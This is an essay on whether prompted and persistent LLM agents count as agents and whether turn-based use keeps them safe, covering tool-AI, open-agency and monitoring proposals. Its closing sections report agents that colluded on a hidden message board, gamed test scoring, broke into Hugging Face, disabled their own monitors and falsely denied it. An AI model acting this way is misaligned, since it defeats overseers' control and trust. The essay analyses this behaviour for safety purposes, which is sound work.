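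The conditions can apply to habits as well as metabolism, because a person's habits can also form a self-sustaining pattern. For example, writing papers helps maintain someone's identity as a philosopher, and that identity makes a bad argument count as a failure. But an event can serve a person's norms without being that person's action, as when a nurse's actions benefit a patient.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because people and machines outside it keep it in existence. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of operations that make up the model, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

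ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because developers chose the measure of error used in its training, and it isn't at risk if it does badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a language model can often find its mistakes when someone asks it to look, but never notices them otherwise. That no longer holds, since o3 checked its own simulation in Szeider's loop and found four bugs without being asked. But detecting errors isn't enough to meet the condition, because a spellchecker does that too and has no stake in correcting them.

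Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models only partially fail the condition that an agent be the source of its actions. A prompt sets ChatGPT going, and it then produces its reply much as a ball rolls downhill, although chance affects the path. But each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and with memory, planning and tools, a model can partly escape this passivity by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. Their case against agency therefore rests mainly on the other two conditions.

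### Hunger and timers

People also respond to outside triggers, as when a phone call interrupts their work or the smell of bread draws them into a shop. If such triggers ruled out agency, people would seldom be agents, and a bacterium responding to sugar in the water would not be one. The condition for agency must therefore concern how the system's own needs and abilities shape its response.

Hunger, unlike a timer, arises from the body's need for food and fades after a meal. The volunteer-rota agent's 7 a.m. timer goes off because the user set it in March, and would go off even if there were nothing to report. The agent's own request to be woken at 3 p.m. is closer to hunger, because the agent chose the time to suit the task. But the task was the user's, and the agent would lose nothing if Saturday's shift stayed empty.

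Nobody chooses to feel hungry either. Evolution shaped the mechanism, much as a designer sets a timer. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept this, because their argument is about what the signal does now. Hunger helps sustain the body that produces it, which a timer usually doesn't do for the agent it wakes.

### People who need a prompt

Some people with brain injuries depend unusually heavily on outside prompts. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a syndrome called loss of psychic self-activation, which doctors have linked to damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, deep in the brain. Patients show almost no initiative, lose interest in activities they used to enjoy and report an empty mind. Some have no other cognitive problem. According to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, patients tend to stay quietly in one place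 all day, but outside stimulation can temporarily restore some activity.

Other patients have adynamia, a loss of drive. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes how they talk about their plans and goals but have difficulty starting or finishing a task. Some people with such problems can do the activity once someone tells them to.

A man with adynamia might plan a meal but begin cooking only when his sister says, "Start now." He would still choose the ingredients, notice when the onions are burning and turn down the heat. It would be odd to say his sister was the one cooking. So a person can need an outside trigger and still be an agent once the activity is under way.

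This comparison supports the case for a chat model's agency only up to a point. The man wanted the meal before his sister spoke, and his body was maintaining itself the whole time. Between calls, a chat model has no active wish for a prompt to trigger, although its weights may contain a tendency to act in certain ways. The patients who report an empty mind are a closer match, but doctors regard their lack of initiative as a serious impairment. Initiative seems to be an important part of human agency but not necessary for each action.

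### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) cite the same three conditions and argue that most AI agents are automated but not autonomous, because people define their tasks. In spring 2026 they ran six agents on a modified version of OpenClaw for about twelve weeks without assigning them a task. To give the agents something to lose, the researchers charged each model call to a budget and treated running out of money as death.

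An early timer woke the first agent every five minutes. The agent mostly just went back to sleep, but dozens of wake-ups a night, at a few cents each, used most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it. The agent then named itself sami and rewrote the file describing who it was around a message to "the next self who wakes up". In this set-up the timer is a little more like hunger, because waking too often brings the agent closer to running out of money.

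But the agents couldn't support themselves. They started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. Sami later sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, a third of a day's allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own. The researchers also created accounts for the agents and repaired failures, so they were doing the nurse's job.

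This was partly because many websites require a phone number or a test to prove that the visitor is human. But Masumori and colleagues also report that a model can be competent at solving a problem it is given, yet much weaker at finding the problems it would have to solve to survive. Barandiaran and Almendros would expect this of a system with no norms of its own. The weakness could also result from training, which rewards models for completing tasks that people set.

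The agents did become more active without being addressed. The researchers called a message spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of such messages grew to a majority. But the steepest rise followed a change to the system prompt. OpenClaw's standard prompt included the words "You have no independent goals" and prohibited self-preservation. The researchers removed both and described the agent as artificial life. They acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own development from the effects of the new wording. Any concern for survival that came from the prompt would be another goal supplied by the designer.

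The table applies the three conditions to a chat, a scheduled agent such as the one with the rota, and a continuous loop such as Headlong.

| Condition | Chat | Scheduled agent | Continuous loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustains itself | No: a company runs it and pays for it | No: it keeps its notes up to date, but others run the server | No: it can edit its own files and code, but others still run the server |
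| Has norms of its own | No: its aims come from the user and training | No: it follows standing instructions | Slightly: it can start its own projects, but its survival doesn't depend on them |
| Is the source of its actions | Slightly: it shapes its reply after the user starts it | Partly: it can plan and request its next run | More fully: each run leads to the next, and it chooses what to do |

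Timers and loops make a clear difference only to the last row. An OpenLife agent would do slightly better in the other two rows, because its spending affects how long it lasts. But even an agent that paid all its own bills would differ from a bacterium, because it wouldn't build the server it pays for or the model that runs on it. People also depend on others, such as farmers and employers, but their bodies turn food into new tissue.

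### Learning from text and learning by acting

*Generating meaning*, by Pezzulo, Parr, Karl Friston and colleagues, bases a different argument on how living things learn. Friston developed the theory of active inference. According to *Active inference goes to school*, a living thing has to stay within a limited range of states, such as a body temperature of about 37°C for a human. The brain predicts what it should be sensing. If the prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act to change what it senses. Someone who feels cold might put on a coat, which also tests the belief that the coat is warm.

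Pezzulo and colleagues call generative AI passive because it learns from data without having to control the results of its own actions. An animal constantly acts on the world to stay alive, and each action tests its understanding. They argue that genuine understanding requires this testing.

An invented example shows what a passive learner can miss. Suppose an organiser sent reminders to 80 of 100 regular volunteers and 20 of 100 newcomers. The reminders had no effect, and 90% of regulars and 50% of newcomers turned up whether or not they were reminded. Of the 100 people reminded, 72 regulars and 10 newcomers turned up, or 82%. Of the others, 18 regulars and 40 newcomers turned up, or 58%. A model that sees only these totals would probably conclude that reminders work. If an agent instead reminded a randomly chosen half of each group, about 70% would turn up with or without a reminder, and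 the agent could find out that reminders make no difference.

This argument was stronger when developers trained models almost entirely on text. Models now also learn by acting. For example, a coding agent may run a program that fails, then earn a reward only if a later attempt passes the tests. Chai and Railton regard every action based on an expectation as a kind of experiment. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, its play improved as they removed human input.

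Three differences remain. Most of what a language model knows still comes from text that other people wrote. Its weights usually stop changing after training, so the rota agent could record the result of the reminder experiment only in its notes. And the reward for passing a test doesn't keep the model alive, so training by acting provides feedback but not the stakes that Pezzulo and colleagues emphasise. It is much harder to test whether understanding requires such stakes than whether it requires feedback.

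Whether a model gets feedback from the world matters more here than whether a user has to prompt it. A model that starts only when a user writes can still try a command and see the result, while a model that a timer runs every hour to predict the next word of a document gets no such feedback.

### Is it the same agent on Tuesday?

Even a system that learns by acting may not be a single, lasting agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue against treating language-model agents as normal agents. To attribute a plan to an agent, we have to be able to tell what the agent is and recognise it again later. They set out four conditions: we must be able to tell the agent apart from its surroundings and from other agents, it must remain the same agent during a session, it must remain the same agent from one session to the next, and its goals and actions must not contradict each other.

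They name four features of language models that undermine these conditions. A model keeps no record between calls, its replies vary by chance, a small change of wording can alter its behaviour, and everything it perceives or does passes through text. In their view, adding a memory store doesn't solve the problem because "Memory is just another form of context", so it changes only what the model reads.

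Suppose two rota agents handle different events but use the same model and share a folder of notes. They could be two agents or one agent doing two jobs. If the harness gives one of them a different folder halfway through the month, it isn't clear whether the old agent has changed or a new one has replaced it. Comparing the weights doesn't settle this, because they were the same throughout.

A stateless model can still be part of a system that has state. When an agent writes "invoice sent" to a file, the agent as a whole changes even though the model doesn't. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes memory as what turns a stateless text generator into an adaptive agent. We could treat the files as the lasting part of the agent and the model as a service the agent uses to think.

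Perrier and Bennett would answer that this makes the agent's identity depend on whoever manages the files. They point out that a human persists no matter how people describe them, a corporation persists through stable legal practices, and a conventional program has fixed code. But a harness is also a conventional program, and it can assign an agent a permanent name, log and set of permissions, much as the law does for a corporation. Models are also taking over more of the file management. *What is Memory-Augmented LLMs?*, an online overview, describes StateLM, a 2026 system in which the model reads material, takes notes and deletes what it no longer needs. StateLM reached 52% on deep research tasks, compared with 5% for standard models.

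Perrier and Bennett also respond to the objection that weights store information much as human memory does. They say that researchers usually can't locate a particular memory in the weights, and that what a model recalls may be wrong. But researchers can't read most memories from a human brain either, and people often misremember. Perrier and Bennett answer the objection that only performance matters by saying that an unstable identity could have serious consequences in high-stakes work. That is a good reason to measure stability, as they recommend, but it doesn't show that an agent can't be stable enough.

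Goal stability seems to vary between models, since GPT-5.1 recovered from inherited goal drift and Qwen3 didn't. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency through properties such as how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it keeps a goal. These properties can come in degrees, so a system can fall between a normal agent and no agent at all.

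Measuring stability won't settle how many agents share a folder. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, which makes that question less pressing. When Tom takes the Saturday shift, the result depends on the user's instruction, the model's message, the timer the harness stored and Tom's consent. We can explain how these led to the result without deciding which part of the software was the agent.

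### What people with amnesia can do with notes

Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to Leonard Shelby, the main character of the film *Memento*. Leonard can't form new memories, so he relies on notes and photographs to remember his goals and the steps towards them. Barandiaran and Almendros describe this as regaining the agency he lost. A persistent agent likewise starts each run with no memory of the last one and reads a file to find out what it was doing.

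*Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, describes a 19-year-old with severe memory problems who learned to use a notebook through six months of intensive training. The patient first learned what each section was for, then practised writing in it, and finally used it in daily life. Most of us would say that someone who reads "dentist at 3" and goes to the dentist is acting as an agent, even if they don't remember making the appointment.

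But a notebook helps only if its owner can use it. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* reports no evidence that Henry Molaison (H.M.), probably the most studied amnesic patient, created or used reminders, perhaps because writing and later understanding them was too difficult. Sousa (2017), in *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit*, reports that another patient's recall improved when tasks were repeated, but that the patient still needed constant monitoring by others.

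Language models are the opposite of H.M. in one respect, because they are best at reading and writing. Their notes can still omit a rule or mislead the next run, as the tests of compaction showed. The comparison is a fairly good reply to the argument from statelessness, since a goal can last without internal memory. It isn't a reply to the argument about norms, because a person with amnesia still gets hungry, feels pain and cares about people without relying on the notebook.

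### Accounts that don't require a living body

Functional accounts define agency by what a system does and how its parts work together, whatever it is made of. One such account treats the mind as drawing inferences from representations of the world. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that, on this account, it is hard to deny that language models are agents, but they reject the account because it makes agency too easy to attain. If any output of a system counted as an action, there would be no difference between riding a bicycle towards a shop and being blown towards it by the wind.

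Functional accounts can be demanding too. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness, but does require that things be "up to" the agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off a table, but not whether it sheds hair. The cat's actions and goals depend on what that particular cat has learned, what it can do and what its surroundings allow, and its actions then change all three.

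Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that single-celled organisms regulate themselves but don't meet the threshold for agency, because their reactions depend on their species and not on what each organism has learned. They concluded in 2024 that language models weren't agents yet either, but suggested that a system with long-term memory and tools for carrying out experiments might be. Persistent agents now have both. The rota agent therefore comes closer to this threshold than a bacterium does, even though Barandiaran and Almendros treat the bacterium as the standard example of an agent. People may disagree about whether an AI system is an agent simply because they started from different examples.

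*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it took different actions. Artificial systems could meet this definition. A chat model that works out what would happen if the user wrote to Priya or to Tom is modelling the user's options, while a model that can send the messages itself may be modelling its own. The definition doesn't require either model to start without an outside trigger, but researchers would still have to show that the model's predictions guide its choice.

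Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an action to come from the system's beliefs and preferences, to follow rationally from them and to be explainable by them. Friston is one of these authors too, but this definition doesn't require the system to maintain a body. They measure agency partly by empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action can determine what it expects to observe:

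empowerment = the largest possible value of I(A; O), over all ways of choosing A

Here A is the action, O is the expected observation and I is the information, in bits, that A and O give about each other. The researchers illustrate this with a T-shaped maze that contains cheese and an electric shock. An agent can go left, go right or first look at a cue.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm and the shock is in the other. Before the agent sees the cue, it expects a 50% chance of cheese whichever way it turns, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If a reliable cue shows that the cheese is on the left, turning left leads to cheese and turning right leads to a shock, so looking at the cue has raised the agent's empowerment to 1 bit. The calculation would be the same if a timer had put the agent in the maze.

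But Wilson and colleagues also say that an action done on another's behalf isn't fully autonomous, because it follows the other's wishes. The rota agent would count as less autonomous for that reason, however often it started itself. The rota agent is also harder to explain than an agent in the maze, whose model represents its beliefs and preferences as explicit probabilities.

Other philosophers think that no arrangement of calls and files could be enough for agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This describes a chess program better than a language-model agent, which can take on almost any goal someone describes and sometimes picks up projects that nobody assigned, as Audel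 did. Training still shaped the inclinations behind those projects, but to make that an objection, Formosa and colleagues would need to explain why it matters more than the influence of genes and upbringing on people.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, focuses on moral responsibility, which requires an agent to make commitments and treat its actions as its own. In Keshet's view, a model's words have meaning only because people's words do, and picking tokens partly at random isn't a choice. Keshet rejects the functionalist reply. If this argument is right, it applies equally to a chat model and an agent that has run for a year, because both produce text in the same way. So it gives no reason to think that a model lacks agency because it needs a prompt.

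### Steering events without full agency

Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models with suitable extensions may already be "autonomous agents" in the sense of automatic systems that are good at carrying out a series of tasks, but that language models are not autonomous agents in the sense of systems that define and govern themselves as people do.

The first meaning concerns whether a system can steer events towards a goal. We can test this without settling the second, for example by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system still reaches the same result. When Priya doesn't answer, the rota agent writes to Tom, and if Tom refused it could write to someone else. Chai and Railton describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and starts itself when it detects dust. They see little reason to deny that it has a low level of agency, although it doesn't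 rebuild itself or care about clean floors. A speck of dust may follow the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but only because the air carries it.

Outside triggers do limit this kind of steering, because a system can't respond to an event if nothing runs it in time. How much they limit it depends on the schedule. In the train ticket example, a more frequent timer would help the agent catch the cheaper ticket, whereas making the agent alive would not help.

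The second meaning matters when we decide who is responsible for harm. Suppose the rota agent gives a volunteer's phone number to a stranger. If Keshet is right, the agent can't be morally responsible for this, however well it fills shifts, and we would have to look for responsibility among the people who built it, set its permissions or told it what to do.

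## Are models safer if they act only when prompted?

Someone could have prevented the phone number leak by reading the message before it went out. In a chat, two limits provide that protection, and a system can have one without the other. A limit on initiation means that the model runs only when a person writes to it. A limit on action means that the model only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Giving a chat model tools removes the limit on action but keeps the limit on initiation. A user still has to ask such an assistant to fill Saturday's shift, but it may then send ten messages before its turn ends.

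### Tools that only give advice

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could limit AI's ability to act by building very capable AI as a tool instead of an agent. By his definition, both work out which action would score best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user what it found, including the alternatives and their likely results. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the proposal at length and argues against it.

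Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one and lets the driver pick another. The program isn't designed to maximise anything by getting the driver to follow its advice, so it has no incentive to trick them. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way, and that programmers could keep the calculation separate from the action in much more capable systems too.

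Like Google Maps, a chat model without tools gives advice and leaves the user to act on it, but it arrives at that advice differently. Programmers chose to rank routes by distance and traffic, and a driver can check both. A chat model is trained to produce replies that people rate highly, so it may favour a persuasive reply over an informative one, and the user can't inspect the criteria it used to choose its words.

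### Dividing agency between people and models

An agent needs a goal, some knowledge of its situation, a way of making plans and the means to carry them out. One person can supply all of these, but they can also come from different sources. A driver using a navigation app chooses the destination and drives, while the app plans the route. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which was set by the person who died. A harness can also combine parts from different sources, for example by giving a model a written goal and passing its plan to a person to carry out.

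A planner doesn't need to share the goal it plans for. A householder, for example, can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to rob the house. It is less clear that developers can train a model to plan well in general without also giving it aims of its own. Soares's argument about long tasks is a reason to doubt that they can.

Eric Drexler based a safety proposal, the open agency model, on this kind of division. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Separate agents then carry out that plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while other systems check the results so that people can revise the plan.

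A charity that wanted more volunteers might ask one model for five plans. A second model might flag that one plan uses phone numbers people gave for another purpose. The committee picks a different plan and gives an agent £200 and two weeks to place advertisements. Another model then reports how many people signed up. Each job ends, and none of the models has to have the goal of making the charity grow.

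Drexler contrasts an open agency, which divides planning and acting between components, with a single agent that does both. A single agent may not reveal its plans and may resist changes to its goal. In an open agency, people can rewrite the goal because it is a prompt, and the plan has to be written out because another component must read it. Drexler accepts that a single agent suits narrow tasks with quick decisions, such as driving, but recommends an open agency for work like building a factory or developing a drug.

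In *Role Architectures*, from early 2023, Drexler also says that models should do "episodic" tasks where possible. Each task then starts from the same weights without memories of the previous one, which makes the model's behaviour more predictable. Persistent memory carries information from one task to the next, so Drexler wants it to be readable enough for people to check where the information came from and how a system uses it, but warns that this may make the system less capable.

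Drexler argued that language models trained only to predict text had reached a high level of intelligence without goals of their own, but noted that further training on human ratings could create strong preferences. Developers have since trained models to finish jobs lasting hours, so that premise is weaker now. But the design doesn't depend on it entirely, since it requires only that models usually do roughly what people intend and that no single mistake can do much damage.

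Keeping tasks short doesn't limit how far ahead a model's plans can extend. As *Role Architectures* notes, a model can propose a long-term plan as a short-term task. For example, it may need only one chat turn to write a ten-year plan.

### What a turn gives an overseer

A model that only gives advice stops at the end of each turn without anyone having to intervene. A user who feels unsure can wait a week, ask a colleague or never reply, and the model does nothing in the meantime. A persistent agent continues by default, because a timer starts its next step even if the user does nothing.

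A turn also leaves a short record. Someone can read a question and a 300-word reply in a couple of minutes, but a run of several thousand calls produces more text than most users would read. Most importantly, a turn can let a person decide before anything happens. The table shows how well different arrangements preserve these benefits.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Who carries out the plan | When a person can refuse |
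|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | The user | The user | Before every action |
| Chat with tools | The user | The harness | After the turn, unless the harness asks earlier |
| Open agency | The people who set the tasks | Separate agents with small jobs | When choosing the plan and between steps |
| Persistent agent | Often a timer or an event | The harness | Where its permissions require approval |

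Software can replace some of this oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction, and that can pause the run and alert the user. But *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, explains that its checks happen alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor finds a problem, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. OpenAI therefore still tells developers to require human approval for consequential actions.

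Human approval won't stop every harmful action. Gwern points out that even careful people miss things, and that they check a tool's answers less as they use and trust it more. Suppose one proposal in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who reads 6 proposals a day and misses a tenth of the harmful ones will approve a harmful one about every 167 days on average. If the reviewer has to read 200 a day and misses half of the harmful ones, that rises to one a day. An agent that asks permission for everything may therefore be more dangerous than one that asks only about its few serious actions.

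### A plan that calls the model again

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac argues that limiting a model to answering questions won't make it safe if its answers are good enough. Veedrac makes the argument through a story about a text-prediction model with better intuition than any human. The model has no wishes and no memory between calls, and in each call it can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thinking.

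The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that is a simple agent loop. The program would ask a language model for ideas, ask it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the code.

The model had been trained to give useful answers, so it could produce this reply without a hidden motive. It needed only the information that language models can turn ideas into simple programs, and the prediction that trying many ideas would probably produce more paperclips than trying one. The resulting program has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, so a model that wasn't an agent has designed an agent.

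If the user ran the program, it might crash or place many unwanted orders. But Veedrac imagines that a capable enough model might, in one call, detect that the programs are badly coordinated and write code to fix this. In later calls, it might add error handling and a shared database. The system around the model would become better organised and more effective at getting paperclips, even though the model never changed.

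Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the plans are, and that agents are merely the most effective way to carry them out. Banning the model from calling itself wouldn't help, because it could recommend calling a different model. An earlier essay, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that the best plan makes the best use of the user's resources, which include the AI itself.

In the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it. Veedrac acknowledges that this counts in favour of a system that isn't an agent, since an agent pursuing paperclips would have tried to persuade the user. The user's review at the end of the turn also worked because the program was short and obviously strange. Someone who asked for business software and received 5,000 lines of code might not notice a loop in it.

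Richards built such a loop in AutoGPT the following year without a model suggesting it, though the results were poor. So the first part of the story was realistic, but the part in which the system organises itself depends on a model that can notice and repair poor coordination, which the models of 2023 could rarely do.

Veedrac's argument also relies on separating agency from optimisation power, the ability to find actions that bring about an otherwise unlikely result. Critics object that the two aren't independent. To find a very good plan, a model has to predict the results of different actions and choose between them on that basis, which is already agency under some definitions. Veedrac concedes part of this, since the model did consider what its program would achieve.

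The objection has less force if we treat goal-directedness, initiation and persistence as separate parts of agency. During the call, the model was goal-directed because it used its abilities to pursue the user's goal. But it couldn't start itself, and its goal ended with its reply. The program would have supplied initiation and persistence. Veedrac's argument therefore works even for a model with some agency, as long as its goal doesn't outlast the turn. If the critics are right that models capable of strong planning tend to have their own aims, turns offer even less protection, because a plan might also serve those aims.

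### When people carry out the plan

A model without an agent loop can still cause harm if a person is willing to follow its plan. In another version of Veedrac's story, the user says that humans will build a paperclip factory and the model will only advise them. The model helps them invent self-replicating machines, which could kill everyone.

In a more ordinary example of the same problem, an organiser might ask a chat model how to find volunteers, and the model might recommend buying a list of phone numbers. The plan could succeed but harm the people on the list, who never agreed to the calls. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a tool's summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to people, or describe it in the most attractive way. The organiser would then approve the plan without realising the harm.

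Turn-based prompting lets the user decide what to do after each reply, which doesn't prevent harm if the user intends it. Sometimes harm also comes from many decisions that each look harmless. Navigation apps, for example, can make traffic worse by sending many drivers down the same route, even though each driver is free to ignore the advice. Reviewing one reply at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

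Relying on people to act still limits the damage, because they work slowly, have second thoughts and may need others to cooperate. Veedrac agrees that it is easier to hold back from a bad plan when there is no agent to carry it out.

### Why tools turn into agents

The limit also has to survive commercial pressure. Gwern argues that users want results more than advice. They would rather arrive at their destination than receive directions, so they will choose agents unless agents are considerably worse. People are also slow. If a person's part takes a share h of the total time, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

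1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes ten minutes, five of which are spent on human approval. If the model becomes ten times faster, the job still takes five and a half minutes, and no further improvement in the model's speed can make the job more than twice as fast as it was originally. As the model gets faster, its owner therefore has more to gain by removing the approval step.

People may also stop contributing much. Gwern describes a form of chess in which humans play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

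Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to look at, what to try and how long to think can learn more from the same effort. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can decide not to act, so it should do at least as well if it has learned when acting doesn't help. GPT-5.4's poor control of its own waiting showed that this condition matters in practice.

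Events since 2023 mostly support the economic prediction. Once models improved, Mistral gave its chatbot scheduled tasks, and OpenAI and Meta released always-on agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

Companies have been slower to remove user approval than to remove prompts. Dots, for example, start work unprompted but still need the user's approval for some actions. This may be temporary, since the formula implies that companies have a growing reason to remove these approval steps. Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the change but not end the pressure for it.

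The evidence on intelligence is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning on tasks that involve using tools has made models much better at long tasks, as Gwern would expect. But much of what they know still comes from predicting text people had already written, which is how Gwern's "tool" learns. The same model can now serve as an adviser or an agent, so a company that wants an agent doesn't have to train one from scratch.

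A forum post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, warns that if models become excellent planners while people use them only for advice, the first good agents will have all that skill from the start. The post considers speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while planners are still weak. In practice, AutoGPT appeared in the same month as GPT-4, so the delay between planners and agents was short.

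### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

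OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, and they were trying to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

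According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took no more than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make it look legitimate, partly because they wrongly believed that OpenAI was using a scorer that would read their transcripts.

All of these agents had started with a task from OpenAI, so a rule that models act only when prompted would have allowed them. They lacked a stopping point. Some had budgets large enough to run for several days, and the loop gave them time to ask questions, receive answers and try again. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down. Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. The joint project needed running loops, but tens of thousands of other agents also ran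 in loops and didn't join it.

The shared record made a bigger difference to what the agents could achieve. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Drexler's model relies on budgets and deadlines to keep each job small, but here the project outlasted the agents that had started it, even though every agent had a budget.

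Agents also joined the attack through the board. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, often soon after finding the board. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it", then continued with the attack.

But the record can't be the original cause, because OpenAI had already erased an earlier one. Agents had been leaving messages for one another in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using with a fresh copy, which deleted everything stored on the old one. Experiments resumed the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of the first new runs in the investigators' data. Erasing the record may therefore not be enough, because agents with the same weights and the same kind of impossible task may rebuild it.

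This points towards training, though the evidence is incomplete. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that Wijk and colleagues call highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, we can't tell whether those on the unreleased model were more likely to join. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated messages from strangers as assignments.

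Some agents near the end of their budgets ran risky experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that others would learn from the results. They were working toward a goal that extended beyond their own runs. We wouldn't expect training that rewarded each agent only for its own task to encourage such sacrifices, so the training to collaborate deserves particular attention.

Other evidence suggests that persistence depends on the model. An OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes a model that spent an hour finding a way around a restriction to follow an instruction. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

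To separate the causes, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could give the model only tasks it can complete, remove the shared channel, shorten the runs or use an older model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the unreleased model at all. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to investigate how both training and the conditions of use produce such motives.

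The investigation shows how much harder oversight is without turns. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of model calls to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal too, since a critic that sides with the planner isn't an independent check. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

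### Two weakened monitors

The cases that OpenAI described in October 2026 were much smaller, and each involved one agent doing routine programming. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the first agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat. Later, during a repair, it applied that instruction to the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team and switched them off. The second agent was moving a program to a new setting and removed its monitor to match an example it was copying. It then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor.

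Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they didn't weaken them by accident. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too eagerly, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company hasn't determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI has also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

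Neither report mentions other agents or a shared board, but in the first case the agent's own record contributed to the confusion. The agent still had a rule and applied it where it didn't belong, whereas agents often lose a rule because a summary omits it. A long ordinary chat could cause the same confusion. In the second case, the agent was copying an example from its current job, so no long history was needed.

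A long run may still make such mistakes more likely. In its July account, OpenAI reported that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training to improve this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

Researchers could help tell eagerness from evasion by giving agents the same job with different obstacles, sometimes a safety monitor and sometimes a part unrelated to safety, such as a usage counter. An agent that was merely too eager to finish should remove both about equally often. One that tended to evade oversight should remove the monitor more often, perhaps even when the monitor wasn't in the way. The false denial doesn't settle the question, because an agent might be hiding what it did or simply describing it wrongly. OpenAI is developing its own tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

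The loop mattered here mainly because it let the agents act before anyone had reviewed the change. In a chat without tools, each model would have proposed new code, and the programmer would have had a chance to notice that the monitor was missing. A harness could provide the same chance by requiring a person to approve any change to monitoring. This requirement would have stopped both agents whatever their motives, and it would work equally well for a job started by a timer.
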